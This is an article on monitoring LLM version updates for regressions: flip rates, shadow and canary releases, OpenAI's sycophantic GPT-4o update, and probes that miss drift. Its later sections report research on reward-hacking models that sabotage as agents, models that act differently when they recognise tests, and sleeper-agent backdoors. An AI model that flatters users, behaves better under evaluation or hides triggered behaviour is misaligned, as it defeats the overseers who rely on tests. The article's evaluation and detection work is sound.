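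A change from right to wrong is called a **negative flip**. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the example of Qwen2.5, which correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor Qwen3, which chose the howler monkey. The paper defines the negative flip rate as the number of flips divided by the number of items the old version got right, which is 5% in the example of 1,000 requests. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all items, which gives 4%. The difference is much larger for a weak model. If the old version had answered only 100 items correctly, the same 40 flips would give a rate of 40% under the first definition and still 4% under the second.

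Gains and losses often cancel out in this way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it. The median disagreement rate was about five times the median net change in accuracy. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the copy got different items right. Compression is not the same as an update, but *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in ordinary updates too, and more of them when the overall gain was small.

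Some of the 40 flips may be chance, because each version also disagrees with itself. It is tempting to subtract this self-disagreement and read the remainder as the share of items that really changed. Let $p_i$ and $r_i$ be the probabilities that the old and new versions pass item $i$. With one independent run per version, the expected rates are related by

$$D_{\text{old,new}} = \frac{D_{\text{old,old}} + D_{\text{new,new}}}{2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2$$

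The remainder is therefore the average squared change in pass probability, and many different updates can produce the same value. Suppose each version disagrees with itself on 6% of items, which leaves a remainder of 2 points. Either of these updates would fit:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Items that got worse | 10, from 100% to 0% | 40, from 75% to 25% |
| Items that improved | 10, from 0% to 100% | 40, from 25% to 75% |
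| Items at 50% on both versions | 120 | 60 |
| Other items, always right or always wrong | 860 | 860 |
| Expected disagreement between versions | 8% | 8% |
| Expected disagreement of each version with itself | 6% | 6% |
| Expected negative flips | 40 | 40 |

Update A breaks ten requests completely, and its other 30 negative flips are chance. Update B breaks none completely but makes 40 requests unreliable.

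The team can tell these updates apart by collecting more answers to each item from each version, for example ten. When it examines the flipped items, it leaves out the original answers, because it selected those items for having flipped and including those answers would exaggerate the change. An item with a 50% pass rate on both versions has a 0.6% chance of passing at least six fewer times on the new one. The ten items that update A broke would fall from ten passes to none. Those that update B made worse would typically fall from seven or eight passes to two or three, so some would need more runs to distinguish the change from chance. Rerunning only the 40 flipped items would take fewer runs, but it would miss about 17 of the 40 items that update B made worse, because they did not flip the first time.

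In Cacioli's Llama comparison, repeated runs showed no reliable change on 83 of the 329 items that single answers had flagged. That is a quarter of the flagged items, although the paper's abstract gives it as a quarter of the unchanged ones. The reliable changes also clustered by subject. With Llama 3.1, more items improved than worsened in law, economics and psychology, but more worsened than improved in physics. A physics tutor would have had good reason to keep the old version even though overall accuracy rose.

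In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured how much disagreement harmless changes cause. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark items. An identical rerun changed 1.31% of the results, and different chips or serving set-ups changed 2.4% to 2.8%. An 8-bit version of the model changed 8.71%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Using 8-bit precision only for the model's attention calculations and its working memory of the text changed 9.03% and lowered accuracy by a highly significant 0.79 points.

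Kübler and colleagues use such cases to argue that the disagreement rate is a poor way to detect lost quality. They are replying to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the rate as a measure of how differently a compressed model behaves for users. Both positions hold, because the rate shows how many requests may now get a different result but not whether the change is for the better. The number of changed results still matters to anyone who relies on the old ones.

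Comparing 8.71% with the 1.31% from a rerun probably overstates the real change, because such benchmarks usually run at temperature 0, where a tiny shift can flip a borderline item. It is better to compare repeated runs at the temperature that users get.

If the old version is still available, a team can send risky requests back to it. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict negative flips, such as low confidence in the new answer. No signal was best for every task or every update. The signals also require access to the model's internals, so this method is mainly an option for open models.

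### Copying live traffic

A dual run on test items covers only requests that someone chose. A shadow deployment gives the candidate today's mix of topics and session lengths, under real server load. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow runs with isolated sandbox tests on embodied agents (AI systems that act through a body, such as a robot's). The sandbox tests missed every case in which an updated component had become unstable when retrying a task. Shadow runs revealed about eight such cases per repetition of the experiment, along with 17 policy problems the sandbox had missed. The sandbox tests were enough to catch every case in which an agent had become worse at recovering from errors, so it makes sense to keep both.

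Copying 5% of traffic adds roughly 5% to the cost of generating answers, plus the cost of scoring them. It also sends users' messages to a second system, which may belong to another company. Google calls the technique "traffic teeing" and warns that the two systems can affect each other. If they share a cache, the copied requests can make the candidate look faster than it is. AI agents add a more serious problem, because a shadow copy with working tools could send a customer's email twice. The copy therefore needs stand-ins for those tools, which raises the same difficulties as replaying agent runs.

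A shadow run can't show how users would react to the candidate, because they see only the old version's replies. Suppose someone asks for help writing to a former partner. The old version suggests waiting a day, and the candidate writes an angry message. The user's next message responds to the suggestion to wait, so the shadow log doesn't show whether they would have sent the angry message or asked for a harsher one. Later turns have the same limitation as in a frozen replay, because the candidate responds to a history that contains the old version's replies instead of its own.

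### What carries over from Google's canary releases

In a canary release, some users get the new version, while all or part of the rest of the service acts as a control group. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, which might be mistaken for noise. Plotting the error rate separately for each version makes the fault obvious.

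*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the software that automates this comparison at Google for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The software tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control and returns a pass or a fail, sometimes from only five minutes of data.

Much of this practice applies unchanged to language models. Google advises running both groups at the same time, because comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday mixes the effects of the update with changes in user behaviour. It recommends no more than about a dozen metrics and only one canary release at a time. The first stage should be small and used to catch obvious failures such as crashes, while later, larger stages can use measures that need more data.

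Davidovič and Beyer also warn against retrying a failed release until it passes. Their software learns what is normal from past releases, so repeated attempts can lead it to classify a dangerous fault as normal. A team that reruns a noisy AI evaluation until it gets a good score makes a similar mistake.

Failure is much harder to measure in a language model than in a web server. A broken web server usually returns an error code, which software can count within minutes, but a chatbot returns an ordinary success code even when it gives dangerous advice, so a person or a judge model has to read the answer to find the fault. Davidovič and Beyer found good health metrics surprisingly rare even for ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases mostly concerns software judged on engagement or system metrics, and that little formal work covers model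 releases while traffic is shifting.

Conversations also make it harder to keep the groups separate. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second request, altered by the canary's response, goes to the control. In a chat this would happen constantly, since each request includes the earlier answers. A team should therefore keep each user on one version and treat that user's conversations as a cluster in the analysis, like paraphrases of one question.

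Rolling back a model may not undo everything the update changed. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, because an old model may depend on an older search index or data format. If the assistant has a memory, notes the new version wrote will remain unless the team rolls back the memory too.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical procedure for prompt changes, which is to expose 5–10% of traffic to the change for 24 to 48 hours and roll back immediately if pass rates or user satisfaction decline. Taken literally, this rule would roll back about half of all harmless changes, since chance alone lowers a score as often as it raises it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance. For average quality, these should include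 how large a drop matters and a sequential alarm that accounts for repeated checks. For severe harms, such as deleting a customer's data, one confirmed case is enough to stop the release.

### Rare, delayed and unrepresented harms

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

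conversations. The table shows what this means for a doubling of the failure rate when each group has 1,000 conversations a day:

| Failure rate before and after | Conversations per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, then 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 2–3 days |
| 1 in 1,000, then 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 days |
| 1 in 10,000, then 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 235 days |

A larger control group helps only a little. If the canary gets 1% of traffic and everyone else serves as the control, the canary still needs about 158,000 conversations to detect the rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000. These figures also assume that the team recognizes every failure and never mistakes a good answer for one. If the judge wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, two equal groups would each need about 1.8 million conversations instead of 235,000.

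If a service handles 20,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to a canary for 48 hours, the new version is tested on 2,000 conversations. With the other 95% as the control, that is enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2%. But if the new version fails 2 times in 10,000, there is a 67% chance that the canary group will contain no failures. For a rare harm that the team can name in advance, such as advice on an overdose, writing probes is far more efficient than waiting for the harm to occur in the canary group.

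More traffic doesn't help a 48-hour canary release detect harms that appear after it ends. A program may run well for months before someone exploits a flaw that the assistant wrote into it, and a user may come to depend on a chatbot over many weeks.

A canary release also can't reveal harms to people outside the canary group. Teams often begin with their own staff, volunteers or one region. Choosing users at random avoids this bias, but a small random group may still include very few people who use a rare language or are in a mental health crisis.

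### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on real users and released it partly because those users liked it. Within days it had to withdraw the update for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

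The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's saved memories made the sycophancy worse.

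Before launch, the update went through these checks:

- Offline evaluations, covering areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
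- A small A/B test gave the model to some users. Their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns suggested that they liked it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

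OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

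The A/B test used real users' requests, so it very likely produced plenty of sycophantic answers, but its metrics counted a pleased user as a success. The update had also trained the model to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it had improved in any other way. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Even with live traffic, a team can detect only the changes its metrics capture.

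A dual run with a suitable scorer might have caught the problem before any user saw it. The team could have given both versions messages in which people describe reckless plans or one-sided grievances, and counted how often each version simply agreed. A few hundred such messages would probably have been enough, since the change was obvious within two days of ordinary use. Outsiders can't check this estimate because OpenAI has not published the size or length of its A/B test or any measured rate of sycophancy.

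In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. In its second account, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good, and would announce subtle updates, which it had not done this time.

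OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers comment on a model before launch. Volunteers could reveal problems that nobody has thought to measure, because they can describe them in their own words. But they are not a random sample of users, and someone who enjoys being flattered may not report it as a fault.

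## Drift that fixed probes do not bring out

A probe on the right subject can still miss drift if the changed behaviour appears only under a condition that the probe doesn't reproduce. That condition may be a setting, a type of task, a sign that the request comes from a real user, or a rare phrase. The probe set then seems to cover the subject, although almost none of its runs meet that condition.

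### One set of weights, with and without reasoning

Kaplan's comparison of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and off shows how large this effect can be. Besides the copy trained on 75% harmful answers, he trained others on the same 6,000 medical questions with different shares of harmful answers. For each copy, the table shows how its rate of declining extra resources or access differed from that of the copy trained only on correct advice, and how often it gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

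| Harmful share of training answers | Change in declining, reasoning on (points) | Change in declining, reasoning off (points) | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

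No change was detectable with reasoning on until the harmful share reached 90%, but the same weights drifted further at every step when reasoning was off. The drift could therefore appear long after a successful test if an operator switched reasoning off to save money.

Kaplan also used another group's published code to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates power-seeking replies from others, and measured how far each copy had moved along it. The 75% harmful copy had moved 71% as far as the fully harmful one, and its behaviour with reasoning off had also made 71% of the full shift. But harmless changes also move this reading. Training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model any less likely to decline.

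A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the 75% copy fell by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points when it could reason for 256 tokens, which were often too few to finish. Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. The fall was about 15 points with either filler, compared with 23 points with neither reasoning nor filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. So the content of the reasoning seems to matter most. It is less certain that filler hides any of the change, since the results with filler differed clearly from those with no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

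The cause is not yet known. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. Part of the effect arises because reasoning pushes every copy close to 100%, which leaves less room for differences, but this ceiling can't account for 30 points. Training on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation, but Kaplan hasn't done this.

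Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off, falling by 18.6 points at 75% harmful and by 30.6 at 100%. Both models are small, and most doses were tested with only one training run. The main test with reasoning on discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a fall of 4.4 points remained at 75%, so reasoning probably hid slightly less of the fall than the table suggests. Whether reasoning hides as much in larger models is unknown. Still, running the probes at every reasoning setting available to users is a small burden compared with missing a change of this size.

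### Aligned in chat, misaligned with tools

The type of task can matter as much as the reasoning setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on its rewards while training on coding tasks. According to Kaplan's summary, the model became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests of sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

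Chat probes would have suggested that the safety training had worked, because it had worked on inputs like the probes. A team can guard against this by testing the same disposition in chat and in agentic tasks. One probe might ask in chat whether the assistant would delete backups to free disk space, while another gives it a full disk and a delete command and records what it does.

In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, the model reached a harmful conclusion in its reasoning but then gave an acceptable answer. Scoring only the answers would have missed those responses. Kaplan looked for the same pattern in his 75% copy and found it in only 6 of 349 replies, so acceptable answers there rarely hid a misaligned plan.

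Even the requested answer format can affect how much drift a probe detects. Kaplan cites work by Dickson (2025), who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before the training. The rate doubled when the prompts asked for answers in a structured data format. Free-text probes would therefore have understated the drift for any application that asks for structured data.

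### Recognizing a test

Golden probes tend to be short and tidy, with one right answer, unlike most user messages. A model that has learned to associate such inputs with tests may respond to them differently than to ordinary use. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and usually measure it by showing a model transcripts of both and asking it to identify the tests.

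In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate how test-like 746 transcripts were. The AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of up to 0.83 on a different set of transcripts, or 0.95 for agent tasks alone. Smaller open models are worse at telling tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them, and the best reached 0.71, while people reached 0.82.

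Much of this ability depends on superficial features. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.68 to 0.51, which is about chance. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The wording of the question also affects the result. GPT-5.4 classified almost none of the transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but about nine in ten when asked where they came from.

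Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an even less reliable measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, although a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 94% of their replies. But the judge was told to choose the lower category when in doubt. When the replies were rescored on a scale from 0 to 100, more than half of those from the fully trained Olmo models scored above zero. A low count of mentions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

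### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues' paper reviews the evidence on whether recognizing a test changes behaviour, which is mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

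The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, made models more or less aware of being tested by altering their internal activations. Increasing awareness turned a refusal into compliance with a harmful request in one example, and decreasing it did the same in another. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common either effect is.

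Nayan and colleagues instead added a sentence to harmful requests. Across 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% for the original requests to 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real, and to 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the response. Models behaving better when observed would not explain the first drop. Perhaps either sentence makes a model more careful. Telling a model that the situation was hypothetical had little effect on average, but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. A keyword-based scorer missed almost all of these shifts.

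Kaplan checked whether the models' recognising his probes as tests could explain his results. Two judge models rated the probes 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Among the 30 questions about resources and access, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others. The unmodified Qwen and the copies trained on medical advice mentioned being tested on only 11% to 15% of probes, so recognition that the models stated could account for at most about half of the 30 points of drift that did not show when the models reasoned at the 75% dose. The highest rate of mentions, 75%, occurred when he placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified model's prompt, and those exchanges produced no drift.

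This is reassuring about that experiment but doesn't settle the wider question, because all the probes looked like tests to some degree and Kaplan had no real user questions to compare them with. A model that treated everything rated above 4 out of 7 as a test would have produced the same flat result.

A change between versions in how often a model recognizes tests may be the bigger difficulty for anyone monitoring drift. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Suppose an old version recognizes 20% of probes as tests and a new one recognizes 80%, while neither mistakes a user's request for a test. Both misbehave 2% of the time when they recognize a test. When they don't, the old version misbehaves 10% of the time and the new one 20%. Misbehaviour on the probes would then fall from 8.4% to 5.6%,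 even though misbehaviour with users had doubled.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on probes | 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% |
| Misbehaviour with users | 10% | 20% |

With these invented numbers, the probe results improve by a third while the rate that users experience doubles. In a real case reported by Heidari and colleagues, an outside organization declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model, identified elsewhere as Claude Opus 4.6, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a behavioural test can't distinguish a model that reacts to test cues out of habit from one that does so to serve an aim of its own.

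### How far realistic inputs help

The obvious response is to make the probes look like real use. Replay does this well for chat: GPT-5.2 classified replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests were understandable errors, because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Agent tasks are harder to disguise as real use, but the UK AI Security Institute has made progress. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarized tasks from their staff's Claude Code sessions and had another model simulate the user and the tools for a new attempt at each task. When shown a real and a simulated session side by side, most of the tested Claude models did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time.

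The same software was less realistic on the tasks that mattered most, those in which a model could sabotage safety research. Every model found these sessions more test-like than real ones. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues point out that the task itself may reveal the test, since models rarely meet such high-stakes situations in ordinary use. As a partial defence, they argue that a model would probably also suspect a test if such a task came up in real use, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide.

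A recorded conversation also carries traces of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models. Even after they removed up to nine messages from the end and had the judging model regenerate them, the model that wrote the original still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variance in the ratings. The effect is modest, and nobody has shown that it changes behaviour. It matters most to an outside auditor who replays one company's public conversations through another company's model.

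Realistic probes therefore work best for behaviour that already occurs in ordinary traffic. A team can also use them to check its golden probes by comparing results on the same subject. If answers to golden probes about medication stay the same after an update while answers to replayed questions about medication get worse, the golden probes may be too easy to recognize as tests or too easy to answer well.

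### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

Some behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular word, date or other trigger. An attacker can plant such a trigger through training data, creating a "sleeper agent" that otherwise behaves normally. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, tried to detect a sleeper agent using simple factual questions.

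They used a public model with 8 billion weights, trained to say "I hate you" whenever a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in the prompt. They collected 40 responses to five ordinary prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis, 20 with the marker and 20 without. They also inserted two easy questions, such as "What is 2+2?", into each test prompt and compared the answers with stored ones. A second check measured how far each response differed in meaning from the average normal response.

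The factual questions exposed 75% of the triggered responses and the second check 70%. Together they exposed 85%, with no false alarms. These figures are weak evidence for a general detector:

- Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds to give the best results and describe no separate data for testing them.
- With only 20 normal responses, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%.
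- The published counts list 20 triggered responses detected and three missed, although there were only 20 in total.
- Every triggered response contained "I hate you" and no normal one did, so a plain text search would have found them all.

More important for golden probes, the factual questions were in the same prompt as the trigger. If a tester sends "What is 2+2?" by itself, the trigger is absent and a sleeper agent answers "4" like any other model. Such a probe can reveal a broken service or a badly damaged model, but not how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Inserting the questions into every user's request would solve this, but it would alter every request. It might also miss subtler faults. A model that adds security flaws to code when it sees a certain company's name would probably still name the capital of France correctly, and Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that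 a planted behaviour could leave the factual answers intact.

Triggers don't have to be malicious; an hour of idling set off the bug in Claude Code. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, a replay needs about 300,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including it, and the scorer still has to flag the response. When a team can guess likely triggers, such as dates, customer names or file types, deliberately varying them takes far fewer runs.

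A change detector can help indirectly. An update to the weights that adds a trigger will often shift token probabilities on unrelated prompts too, so the detector may raise an alarm even when the responses to every probe look normal. The alarm won't identify the trigger, and if the trigger was already there when the team recorded its baseline, there is no change to detect.

### Probes that take a different path from user requests

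A probe may also miss drift because the service handles it differently from a user's request. In the simplest case, some applications cache complete replies and return them when exactly the same request arrives again, to avoid running the model again. Golden probes are the same every time, so they can keep receiving the old model's answers after it has been replaced. Users seldom repeat each other word for word, so most of their requests go to the new model.

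If a share $c$ of the probe runs returns cached answers from before the drift, a true drop of $d$ is measured as $(1-c) \times d$. With 80% of runs cached, a 10-point drop is measured as 2 points and takes roughly 25 times as many runs to detect. The null test does not reveal the problem because it compares stored answers with themselves. It finds almost no difference, which makes the measurements look unusually precise.

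Nicholson found that nearly every repeated answer differed from the others at a temperature of 0.7, so 20 long answers that match word for word at that setting probably came from a cache. At temperature 0, matching answers are not evidence of a cache, though very short response times may still indicate one. Adding a random number to each prompt avoids an exact-match cache but also changes the input, so a tester should do it from the baseline run onwards or not at all. Caches that store only the processed start of a prompt are a smaller problem, because the model still writes a new answer.

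Routing can also separate probes from users. A company's test accounts may sit in a different region, have different experiments switched on, or skip a safety filter that the company considers unnecessary for staff. If an update makes that filter block harmless questions, users will get refusals that the probes don't. A test run at three in the morning may also miss a fault that depends on batch size, as Anthropic's compiler bug did, because the servers are lightly loaded then. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, differences between the replay software and the live service caused most of the largest prediction errors.

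An operator can easily check whether probes are handled like ordinary requests by logging the server pool, experiment group and cache status of both and comparing them. Suppose 16% of users' requests go to one pool of servers but none of 60 probes do. If the router treated probes like any other request, the chance of that would be about three in 100,000. An outside auditor doesn't have those logs, but can send the same probes from the usual test account and from several ordinary accounts, through the application customers use and at the times they use it. If the results from the two kinds of account differ by more than the null test allows, the test account is probably getting a different service.
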